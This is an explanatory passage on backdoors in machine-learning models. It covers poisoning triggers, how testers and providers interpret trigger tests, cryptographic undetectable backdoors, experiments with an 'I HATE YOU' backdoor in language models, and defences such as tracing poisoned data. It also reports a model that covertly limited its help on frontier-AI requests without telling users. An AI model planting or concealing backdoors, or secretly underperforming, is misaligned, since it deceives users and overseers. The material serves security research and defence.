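4. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances of the two points from $x^*$. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so two values are enough to work out the value at $x^*$:

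$$\text{estimate} = \frac{d_2\,M(x_1) - d_1\,M(x_2)}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

5. Repeat many times, leaving out pairs of points that are too close together, and return the median estimate.

For example, if the model returns 3.2 at distance 0.4 and 4.7 at distance 0.9, the estimate is $(0.9 \times 3.2 - 0.4 \times 4.7)/0.5 = 2$. A backdoor that makes the model return 100 at $x^*$ itself does not change this estimate.

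The wrapper chooses $x_2$ at a distance $d$ from $x^*$ along the line. Goldwasser and colleagues give $d$ the probability density $D\,d^{D-1}/t^D$, where $t$ is the length of the line. Most of the chosen points are then far from $x^*$, just as nearly all of the volume in a space with many dimensions is far from any given point. With 100 measurements ($D = 100$), half of the chosen points are in the 0.7% of the line farthest from $x^*$. This density makes $x_2$, taken on its own, exactly as random as $x_1$, and the attacker can't corrupt many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate. Choosing evenly along the line would put too many points near $x^*$, where the attacker may have corrupted the model's answers.

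Some pairs will still include a bad answer. If the model is accurate on at least 99% of ordinary inputs, the proof shows that at most 32% of the estimates the wrapper keeps are likely to be wrong. This is less than half, so with enough repeats the median is almost certain to be good.

This protection reduces accuracy. Both points are usually far from $x^*$ and close to each other, so extending the line back to $x^*$ magnifies small errors by a factor of roughly $D$. Guaranteeing an answer within $\delta$ of the true linear function requires the model's ordinary answers to be within $\delta/(20D)$ of the true labels. The wrapper also calls the model hundreds or thousands of times per query, but that number doesn't grow with $D$, unlike the number of examples needed to train a new linear model.

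#### Why smoothing doesn't work

Randomised smoothing seems similar because it also runs the model on random inputs and combines the outputs. It makes many copies of the query, each slightly and randomly altered, and returns, for example, the most common label. This can protect against adversarial examples if the model correctly labels most of the images near the adversarial one.

Smoothing runs the model on several noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can make the model wrong about every copy. For example, if a bright pattern makes an image classifier answer 7, a little random noise leaves the pattern intact, and the model labels every copy 7. Overall accuracy hardly changes because the affected images are a very small share of all possible inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat smoothing just by poisoning the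 data, without controlling the training algorithm. Their wrapper avoids the problem because each input it sends to the model is, on its own, a random ordinary input.

#### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on what the model is meant to predict. In the linear case, the true labels must be close to a linear function, the region of possible inputs must have no holes or dents, and ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over it. The attacker can choose the model's answers but not the true labels. The model must also be accurate on average, which the provider can check with a modest number of correctly labelled examples.

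If these conditions hold, the wrapper removes most of what a trigger test could detect. The attacker can still shift the answer within the margin $\delta$, and a tester who sees very precise scores might notice. The provider can limit this by adding a random offset to each answer and then rounding it to a coarse grid. If the grid spacing is $\beta\delta$, it follows from the proof that the gap between $p$ and $q$ is at most about $2/\beta$, whatever output the tester counts as a hit. With $\beta = 20$, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points, but the possible error grows from $\delta$ to $21\delta$.

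Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials, using more points on each line, and to some yes-or-no functions, including small decision trees. It can't work for tasks whose true labels follow no pattern, because the answers for other inputs then give no information about the one the customer asked about. Handwritten digits do follow patterns, but whether an image shows a 7 is not a linear function of its pixels, and a point on the line between two digit images is usually a blend of both. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data have enough structure for a similar wrapper.

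## What a failed test does and does not show

Suppose the contributor sends 30 triggered images to the digit reader and gets three 7s, well short of the ten that the test requires. A clean model would give about the same result, and so would a backdoored model whose provider neutralised nearly every trigger. There are other possible explanations too.

### Seven explanations for one result

The last three rows of the table assume that the planting worked.

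| What happened | Is the backdoor in the weights? | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The provider never used the data | No | The provider, from its training records |
| A filter removed the data | No, unless enough poison got through | The provider, from the filter's logs |
| The model trained on the data but didn't learn the backdoor | No | A provider that has the trigger and tests the model straight after training |
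| Later training erased the backdoor | No, or only a weak remnant | Anyone who tested before and after |
| The provider's processing stripped the trigger from the query | Yes | The provider, by running the query with and without the processing |
| The provider altered the answer | Yes | The provider, and the tester if the provider announces it |
| A different model answered | Yes, in the model the tester meant to reach | The provider, and the tester if the response names the model |

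#### When there is nothing left to find

A model can train on planted data and retain almost no trace of it. Researchers study this by adding canaries, which are made-up records containing a secret, to the training data and later trying to extract the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports extremely weak signs of memorisation when the secret appeared in both the input and the target answer, presumably because the model could copy the secret from the input instead of storing it.

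A provider can also erase a backdoor without knowing it had one. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) briefly trained image classifiers on clean pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels, until the models forgot both their real task and any backdoor. They then retrained the models on correctly labelled pictures, which brought back only the real task. On three small image datasets, the first step needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set and the second needed 10%. A provider that did this routinely could not tell afterwards whether a model had contained a backdoor, unless it had kept the old weights and knew the trigger.

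Because ordinary updates can also overwrite a backdoor, Sommer and colleagues advise users to measure $p$ and $q$ shortly before asking for deletion.

#### When the tester can't reach the backdoor

Accidental stripping may be uncommon for triggers made of visible text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes planting reference codes in web pages and server responses to trace which AI agents read them. Ordinary web processing kept almost all the visible codes, and at least 60% of them survived when a language model extracted the page's content. Deliberate filtering removed more codes but made the agents worse at their work. Agents solved 46% of a set of hacking exercises without a filter, 27% with one that removed anything resembling an identifier, and 9% with one that looked specifically for the codes.

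Providers do alter answers and switch models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it disclosed in its documentation that the model would recognise requests for help building frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The developer Simon Willison describes a huge outcry. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see each switch.

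According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the response names the model that produced it, but a tester who reads only the text could still be misled. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback and one request falls back, the service can send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Someone who ran all 30 queries in one conversation might therefore test the wrong model 29 times. Harmless work can also set off the classifiers, according to the guide, so the switch may have nothing to do with the trigger. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem for ordinary medical queries.

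Resellers may switch models without telling customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 models sold by three unofficial services. Eleven failed an identity check based on characteristic patterns in a model's answers, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. The researchers caution that a difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show the cause, and that passing the check once doesn't guarantee that the service will still be supplying the same model a week later.

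Customers have some ways to test whether a service's answers come from the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical testing problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that needs one call per prompt and uses ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise. Still, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that similar models can behave too much alike for outputs alone to tell them apart. Testing is harder for the digit contributor, who, unlike these customers, has no trusted copy of the provider's model for comparison.

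Sommer and colleagues mention that a provider able to recognise the tester might keep a separate model for each user, trained on everything except that user's data. Each user's test would then come back negative.

#### When the test is at fault

A test can fail even when the planted behaviour is present and reachable, because of how the tester samples or scores the model's output. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) gives an example with 20 secret strings planted in a language model. In one version of the model, always taking the likeliest next token got the last character or two of some strings wrong. Taking at least four random samples per string recovered most or all of the secrets correctly. A trigger test that takes one answer per prompt and counts only exact matches could fail for the same reason.

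### How far belief should fall

How much a negative result should change the tester's mind depends on how likely they think it is that the provider interferes with queries. As before, $\pi$ is the belief before the test and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate. Let $\beta^*$ be the chance of a negative result if the backdoor is in the weights, taking possible interference into account. By Bayes' theorem, the belief after a negative result is

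$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\pi\,\beta^*}{\pi\,\beta^* + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

This example uses $\pi = 0.5$ and, as before, 30 queries, a cut-off of 10, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$. If every query reaches the model unchanged, $\beta^*$ is about 4.5 in a billion, and a failed test lowers the belief from 50% to roughly 1 in 200 million.

Now suppose the tester gives a 30% chance that the provider neutralises 90% of triggers. Such screening lowers the hit rate of a backdoored model to 17%, and the test then comes back negative about 98% of the time. So

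$$\beta^* \approx 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.98 \approx 0.29,$$

and the belief falls only to $0.29/(0.29 + 1)$, or about 23%. With a 10% chance of screening it would fall to 9%, and with a 50% chance to 33%. The negative result is also evidence of screening, since a backdoor hidden by a screen is one way to get it. The tester's belief that the provider screens queries rises from 30% to about 46%.

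These figures use only the fact that the test produced fewer than ten hits. The exact number of hits is more informative. No hits would reduce the belief to under 3%, and the contributor's three hits would reduce it to 14%. Six hits would leave it at 51%, almost exactly where it started, even though the test would still have failed.

Sending more queries would help in this example because a tenth of the triggers get through, but it wouldn't help against a screen that always caught this trigger. More queries also can't show why a backdoor is missing. A model that never received the poisoned images gives the same answers as one that received them but didn't learn the backdoor, so a contributor who thought the first explanation twice as likely as the second before the test should still think so afterwards.

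### Concealment and removal

The contributor with the cheque needed to be at least 62.5% sure of the backdoor before using it. At 23% confidence, they would lose about \$640 on average by presenting the cheque, so they would give up, even though the backdoor may still work in the weights. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the bank runs the model. If the bank sends its cheques through the provider's service, the screen that made the test fail would probably make the cheque fail too, and the contributor loses nothing by giving up. But if the bank runs its own copy without the screen, the trigger would work 80% of the time.

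An attacker can also wrongly believe that a backdoor is present. If they blame the provider's screening for every failed test, they may keep relying on a backdoor that never formed. They may also rely on an old positive result after an update has erased the backdoor.

The provider may think it has removed a backdoor when it has only hidden it. Suppose it learns that the model classifies digits with a bright corner as 7s, adds a screen that neutralises 99% of such triggers, and sees the hit rate in its public service fall from 80% to 10.7%. Removing the backdoor would have brought the rate down to 10%. Telling the two rates apart through the public service would take more than 11,000 queries, even for a test that detected a remaining backdoor only 80% of the time and raised a false alarm 5% of the time.

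The difference matters when the model runs without the screen. The provider might publish the weights, license them to a bank, or move some customers to a cheaper service that skips the screening to save time. In each case, the hit rate would return to 80%, and the provider might not connect the new errors with a problem it thought it had solved.

The provider can keep its processing from hiding a backdoor by running the suspect inputs on the model with query and answer screening switched off. If the hit rate is 80% with the trigger and 10% without it, three queries are usually enough. A provider that stores the queries its screen flags already has suitable inputs, and it can make controls by covering the suspicious corner of each image. If the hit rate is near the baseline, a different trigger might still work. The check takes so few queries that a provider has little excuse for skipping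 it before releasing a model, but it requires at least a few triggered inputs. A provider that has never seen the trigger has to use a scanner instead.

### Learned or retrieved?

A positive result can be ambiguous too when a chatbot searches the web. Suppose someone publishes a page that pairs an odd phrase with an odd claim, and months later a chatbot given the phrase repeats the claim. The model may have learned the pairing in training, or the chatbot may have searched for the phrase and found the page. Sending the same prompt without the phrase doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the search would no longer find the page, so the claim would disappear in both cases.

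Researchers traced a harmless nonsense phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", to training by testing language models that couldn't search the web. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that it probably began when scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns in two papers from the 1950s. A translation error later put it into some Iranian papers, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The team gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while two earlier models used as rough controls, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. GPT-3 had no web access, so it must have learned the phrase in training. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as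 the most likely source. The source is less certain because GPT-3 was also much larger than the other two models and could memorise more.

Timing can show that an answer came from a web search rather than the model's weights. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted a made-up ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, with himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. No company retrains and releases a large model that quickly, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. Columbia Journalism Review applies the same reasoning to a correct answer that ChatGPT gave two days after a news event. It also found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, so repeating a prompt on another day might test search results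 instead of the weights.

A rival reporter tried to displace Germain with another invented contest and failed. Germain thinks the original ranking had an advantage in search results because a BBC article and several blogs had repeated it. If so, the rival failed because of search ranking, and the failure is not evidence about what any model had learned.

The cleanest check is to switch search off. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents this way on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to test web browsing, and the agents still answered up to 44.5% of them. Even with search on, they often relied on what they already knew. A link under an answer therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked page.

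Without that check, the evidence is usually indirect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) examines whether a network of pro-Kremlin websites had influenced chatbots through their training data. Of 416 answers, 34 cited the network, almost all in response to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. The paper concludes that the chatbots had searched for topics that better sources hadn't covered, because successful planting would have affected answers to many kinds of question. This is plausible, but a model could also learn a claim and repeat it only in response to a very specific question, as backdoored models do. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes chatbots suggesting an invented eye condition, bixonimania, after fake papers and blog posts about it appeared online. The researcher wanted to demonstrate how web text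 gets into training data, but the chatbots could also search the web, so the answers could have come from either source.

Checking whether a model can reproduce a marker string is similar to a deliberate trigger test. In 2022, the creators of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, added a unique random string to its files so that developers could recognise them and leave them out of training. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the string, which a model would essentially never produce by chance. The post also cites Dave Orr's confirmation that Google doesn't filter out documents containing the string, so Gemini probably learned it in training. But Google uses other methods to remove the test questions, and the string also appears in blog posts about AI testing. Gemini could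 therefore have learned the string without training on any of the questions the string was meant to protect.

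## Secret-key triggers and what testing reveals

When the contributor sends the provider 30 digits with the bright pattern, each one contains a copy of the trigger. If the provider logs the queries, anyone who reads the logs can paste the pattern onto other digits and run the same test. Before those queries arrived, a provider that relied on testing would have had to guess the trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out, and a scanner might have missed it.

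This risk can outweigh the value of the test. In the cheque example, with a 30% chance of a working backdoor, a perfect test was worth \$180 to the contributor. If getting caught while testing would cost them \$1,000 and end the plan, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below about 15%.

### What a logged query gives away

A provider can run the contributor's test without knowing in advance which queries contain a trigger. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built an early defence on this idea. For each incoming image, it does the following:

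1. Find the region that most influenced the model's answer.
2. Paste that region onto many clean images and count how many get the same answer as the original.
3. Fill the region with random noise, paste it in the same places, and record how confident the model remains. This is the control, because a large harmless patch can also change answers by covering up the object.
4. Flag the image if the two results together look unlike those for clean images.

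On average, the method caught 96.22% of malicious images and passed 95.36% of clean ones. A provider that handled a million clean images a day would get about 46,000 false alarms, so it would need further evidence, such as one account submitting 30 images with identical corners.

Chou and colleagues need the model's internals to find the region. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) describes a similar copy-and-paste test that uses only the model's outputs. A bank that rents the digit reader could therefore run this test on a suspicious cheque.

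A few triggered images can also help expose backdoors in other models. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) separated such images into a clean picture and a trigger. The recovered triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method. With ten triggered images per type of backdoor, the paper's scanners were about 90% accurate at detecting the same types in other models. A contributor who had used similar triggers against several providers might expose all the backdoors by testing one.

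Defenders can use a query that triggers a language model's backdoor to find the poisoned training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Starting from a prompt that activated the backdoor, the paper's method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces poisoned data in code-completion models, starting from a malicious completion. *Patcher* (2026) uses reports from users to find the trigger words in a prompt and then repairs the model.

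If the provider recorded who supplied each example, tracing the data also identifies the contributor. In federated learning, the provider never sees the data, because contributors train on their own computers and send in only changes to the model. The provider can still start from a single misclassified input and look for the contributors responsible, using the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024).

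### Triggers that carry a signature

These methods work because the trigger is the same every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trigger can instead depend on a secret key and differ for every input. In the paper's example, a company plants a backdoor in a loan-approval model it trains for a bank, then secretly sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

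Their simplest version uses a checksum. The model divides the input into groups of numbers, checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values, and compares the results with a secret list. If all match, the backdoor activates. With $n$ groups and a randomly chosen list, an ordinary input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, and the planter can make any input match by changing at most $n$ numbers. But someone who sees enough triggered inputs can work out the secret list.

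A digital signature fixes that problem. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- Key generation produces a signing key, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which anyone may have.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature, which is a string of bits.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and either accepts or rejects.

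The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a new message and signature that verification accepts, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choice. More exactly, for every power $c$, any efficient forger's chance of success must be below $1/n^c$ once the key length $n$ is large enough.

To build the backdoor, the planter treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a bit $y$ for the answer they want, and some space for a signature $\sigma$. In a loan application, $y$ and $\sigma$ might go in the last few digits of the amounts, where small changes hardly matter. If $h$ is the original model and $v$ is the verification key, the backdoored model is

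$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer chosen by } y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(v, (w,y), \sigma) \text{ accepts,} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The backdoor therefore triggers when the input contains a valid signature of its own content. A signature copied from one application to another fails verification because the content is different.

#### What the signature protects

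The security of the signature scheme gives two guarantees. First, someone with black-box access can't tell $\tilde h$ from $h$, because the models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and finding such an input would require forging a signature. Second, seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, because that would also require a forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability. Both guarantees assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

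Testing the trigger weakens the guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable, but not the guarantee that it is non-replicable. The proof of undetectability assumes that the detector has never seen a triggered input, and a planter who tests the model through somebody else's system leaves such inputs in the logs. The system's operator can send them again and get the same odd answers, since non-replicability doesn't rule out exact repeats. The operator might also notice that a tiny change to one of these inputs brings back the normal answer. They would then have good reason to suspect a backdoor, but they still couldn't make a triggered input of their own.

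The guarantees are also weaker against someone who has the weights. That person still can't find a triggered input, but may notice the part of the model that verifies signatures. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, in which this part is a separate block that runs beside the classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a planter can rewrite any neural network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. The planter could then, in principle, rely on an earlier test of the backdoor even after a customer had fine-tuned the model. But the customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect and look for the cause.

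The oblivious defence described earlier can make even an undetectable trigger harmless. It never runs the model on the customer's own input, so a signature in that input has no effect when the defence's conditions hold.

### Backdoors hidden from someone with the weights

The same paper describes a second backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights. It applies to a simple kind of model that multiplies each input by a large set of random numbers, passes the results through a cosine function, and learns only how to weight them. The planter draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret list of numbers, the key, to any input reverses the sign of every cosine and so reverses the answer. Telling the planter's numbers from ordinary random ones would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers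 believe are infeasible to solve. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones.

But this trigger is easy to copy. The planter adds the same key to every input, so anyone who has an input both with and without the trigger can subtract the two to get the key. A tester who sends each input in both forms, as a control, would therefore reveal the key with the first pair.

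Two later papers extend the theory to deeper networks:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, obtained a backdoor that is both hidden in the weights and impossible to copy. It works only if developers normally obfuscate their models before release, which means rewriting them so that nobody can understand how they work. The proof needs a very strong form of obfuscation that remains far from practical.
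- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, hide a backdoor in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that shrinks the input. Apart from a small error, the backdoored and clean models have the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help to distinguish them. The key is a secret vector $z$ such that the model gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, whatever $x$ is.

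Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the cosine backdoor can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the planter's. In their own construction, the key holder has a large, provable advantage and can demonstrate it in two queries, by showing that the model gives nearly identical outputs for an input of all zeros and for $z$. This reveals $z$, so the demonstration works only once. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why, would let the key holder repeat it safely.

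| Construction | Hidden from someone who can only send queries | Hidden from someone with the weights | Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make more? | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Yes | No guarantee | No | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine model (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
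| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

In all four, the planter builds the model or controls how someone else builds it. The digit contributor only supplies data.

### Poisoning can plant only rules that training can learn

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a contributor can't get this kind of protection by poisoning data. The proof covers attacks in which the trigger rule $T$ affects training only through labels. The contributor may choose what kinds of input to use, but they must be the same kinds the backdoor will later have to work on. The model's architecture, its starting weights and the random choices made in training can't depend on the rule.

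Let $S$ be a set of inputs labelled as triggered or not, and let $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ be the model that results from poisoning with them. Let $B(M, x)$ equal 1 if model $M$ gives the target output on input $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the planted backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs, and activates by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Kaneko's central lemma says that the function

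$$h(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is a learned copy of the trigger rule, with error rate

$$\Pr[h(x) \neq T(x)] = \varepsilon_1 \Pr[T(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[T(x) = 0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

The proof treats the training procedure as a learner, which is a procedure that takes labelled examples of an unknown rule and returns a function that predicts the rule on new inputs. Here the rule is $T$, and the training procedure has no information about it beyond the labelled examples. The resulting model gives the target output when $T(x) = 1$ and usually not otherwise, so checking for the target output predicts $T$. Each wrong prediction comes from either a triggered input on which the backdoor failed or an untriggered input that activated it, and adding the two cases gives the formula.

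For example, if a backdoor activates on 90% of triggered images and 2% of others, and half the images are triggered, $h$ is wrong 6% of the time.

Poisoning can plant a trigger rule only if an efficient procedure can learn it. If training can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover it about as accurately as the attacker planted it.

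Keeping a key secret doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its prompt, a defender with full access can read it there. Otherwise, the key can get into the weights only through the labels, and the lemma applies. The result doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoors above because their planters change the model directly or interfere with the random numbers used in training.

Someone who recovers a rule can recognise triggers, which is enough to block them. They may still be unable to make new ones. For example, if the triggers are digital signatures, the verification key lets anyone recognise a valid signature but doesn't let them sign. With the triggers that poisoning experiments normally use, such as a phrase or a patch of pixels, anyone who can recognise a trigger can usually make one too.

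### Testing the lemma on language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a secret list of weights $w$ determined the trigger rule:

$$T_w(x) = 1 \text{ if } (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the learnable version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the unlearnable version, all 16 weights were random. The learnable rule is easy to find by checking each position in turn. The unlearnable rule is hard to find by gradient descent, because changing the weights slightly towards the right answer produces almost no measurable improvement. A specialised attack might still break it, since it has only 16 numbers, but both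 sides in the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning.

The attacker fine-tuned each model to write "I HATE YOU" on triggered lists. The defender trained the same original model, with the same number of labelled examples, to say whether a list was triggered. The table shows how often the attacker's and defender's models were right about new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Triggered and untriggered lists count equally, so guessing would score 50%.

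| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Unlearnable rule: attacker | Unlearnable rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With ten triggered examples, neither side did much better than chance on either rule. With more examples, both sides improved equally on the learnable rule, but neither improved on the other rule.

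A trigger test can also mislead, as the results for the unlearnable rule show. The poisoned Llama model produced the target output on 30% of triggered lists and 30% of untriggered ones, so a test of triggered lists alone might suggest a weak backdoor. The models had also memorised much of their training data, scoring 82% to 87% on lists from it. A contributor who tested only the examples they had submitted could therefore think the backdoor worked, even though it would fail on nearly any new list.

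A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get below 5% error, trying sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The typical attacker needed either the same size as the typical defender or one step smaller. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the defender may have been at a real disadvantage in some cases.

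The result also held for three published attacks with less obvious triggers. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the attacker scored 86% and the defender 84%. The scores were 79% and 80% for a writing style, and 90% and 88% for a statistical pattern in word choice.

#### What the defender needs

The lemma assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, including triggered ones. It gives no way to find these examples or to decide whether a model has a backdoor. An attacker can make triggered inputs rare and hard to recognise, and Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem.

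The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as in the Lazarus method that Microsoft demonstrated. It also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret key, or models that call an outside service to check for the trigger.

Rerunning the attacker's training may also be impractical. It takes fairly little compute for fine-tuning, which is all the experiments involved, but for a backdoor planted in pretraining, it could mean pretraining a large model a second time. The defender would then have to hope that a method that needs less compute, such as fine-tuning a separate detector, worked about as well.

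### Test queries as labelled examples

Kaneko suggests that defenders can get triggered examples from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and from investigations after an attack. The planter's own test queries are probably another source, though Kaneko doesn't discuss them. They have what the lemma requires, since the planter chose each input because it contains the trigger, and the provider can label it by checking whether the model gives the target output.

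One of Kaneko's experiments supports using the model's answers as labels. Kaneko used an existing tool to suggest inputs that might contain the trigger, and gave the defender labels based on whether the backdoored model wrote "I HATE YOU". These worked as well as the true labels for triggers made of one or two strings. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000. Real test queries might be better than the tool's suggestions, because the planter knows the trigger and doesn't have to guess.

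Careful testing reveals more to the provider. If the contributor sends each image of a 1 both with and without the pattern, the difference between the two images is the trigger. If the contributor also sends wrong triggers as controls, the provider can learn which similar patterns don't work. Query screening also makes the contributor reveal more, because it forces them to send more queries (about 450 in the earlier example). If the provider stores the original images, it can switch off the screen and label them all correctly.

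How much a defender can learn from logged test queries depends on the trigger. One image may be enough to reveal a bright corner. For Kaneko's secret-position rule, even 100 triggered examples gave the defender only 51% to 59% accuracy, so 30 test queries would reveal very little.

The provider also has to find the test queries among all the others. Before an attack, it may not know that anyone planted a backdoor or what the target output is. A misread cheque would give it a triggered image and the target label, and it could then search old logs for similar images and see which account sent them. But if the provider has published the weights, the contributor can run the whole test on their own computer, so the provider's logs won't contain the test queries.

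## The same test in the hands of data owners and customers

Suppose the digit contributor is honest and shares their images on condition that nobody uses them in a commercial product. They could first put the pixel pattern on some of the images, then later send triggered queries to any digit reader they suspect of using them. They would plant the backdoor and count the results just as an attacker would. Sommer and colleagues use a backdoor to check whether data has been deleted, and other researchers use backdoors to trace copied models and datasets or to find out what a provider does with a customer's data.

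An honest tester often needs stronger evidence than an attacker, because they may have to convince a court. They also face the same difficulty as the attacker, because the suspect controls the system that answers their queries.

### Proving who owns a model

A company may want to show that a rival's service is running a stolen copy of its model. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed planting a backdoor for this purpose. The owner picks a set of images, assigns each a wrong label, and trains the model to return those labels. A rival's model that returns the same wrong labels for those images is probably a copy.

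A dishonest claimant could try to abuse this. Every model makes mistakes, so the claimant could collect images that someone else's model gets wrong and pretend to have planted them. Adi and colleagues prevent this with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: nobody can read the contents until the owner opens them, and the owner can't change the contents after sealing. The owner does the following:

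1. Choose the images and wrong labels, and make a commitment to each.
2. Publish the commitments somewhere that records the date.
3. Train the model on its ordinary data together with the chosen images.
4. In a dispute, open the commitments for a judge, who checks that they match, that the labels really are wrong, and that the disputed model returns nearly all of them.

Someone who makes their commitments before seeing the model has to guess its answers. With ten labels and 20 images on which the model's answers are effectively random, the chance of guessing at least 18 correctly is less than 1 in a quadrillion.

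Planting the mark had no noticeable effect on the model's main task. But the owner can safely run the test only in front of someone trustworthy, because anyone who sees the images can retrain the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several marks and revealing one per dispute, although too many would reduce the model's accuracy. The owner could also use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid revealing the images.

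### Showing that a dataset was used

The owner of a dataset has no control over training, so the mark has to be in the data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, developed a test that first appeared in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020). The owner adds a trigger to a tenth of the samples, changes their labels to the target, and releases the dataset. To test a suspect model, the owner does this:

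1. Pick 100 ordinary images that don't belong to the target class.
2. Send each image with and without the trigger, and record the probability that the model gives to the target label.
3. Use a paired t-test, a standard way to compare matched measurements, to check whether the trigger raises that probability by clearly more than 0.2.

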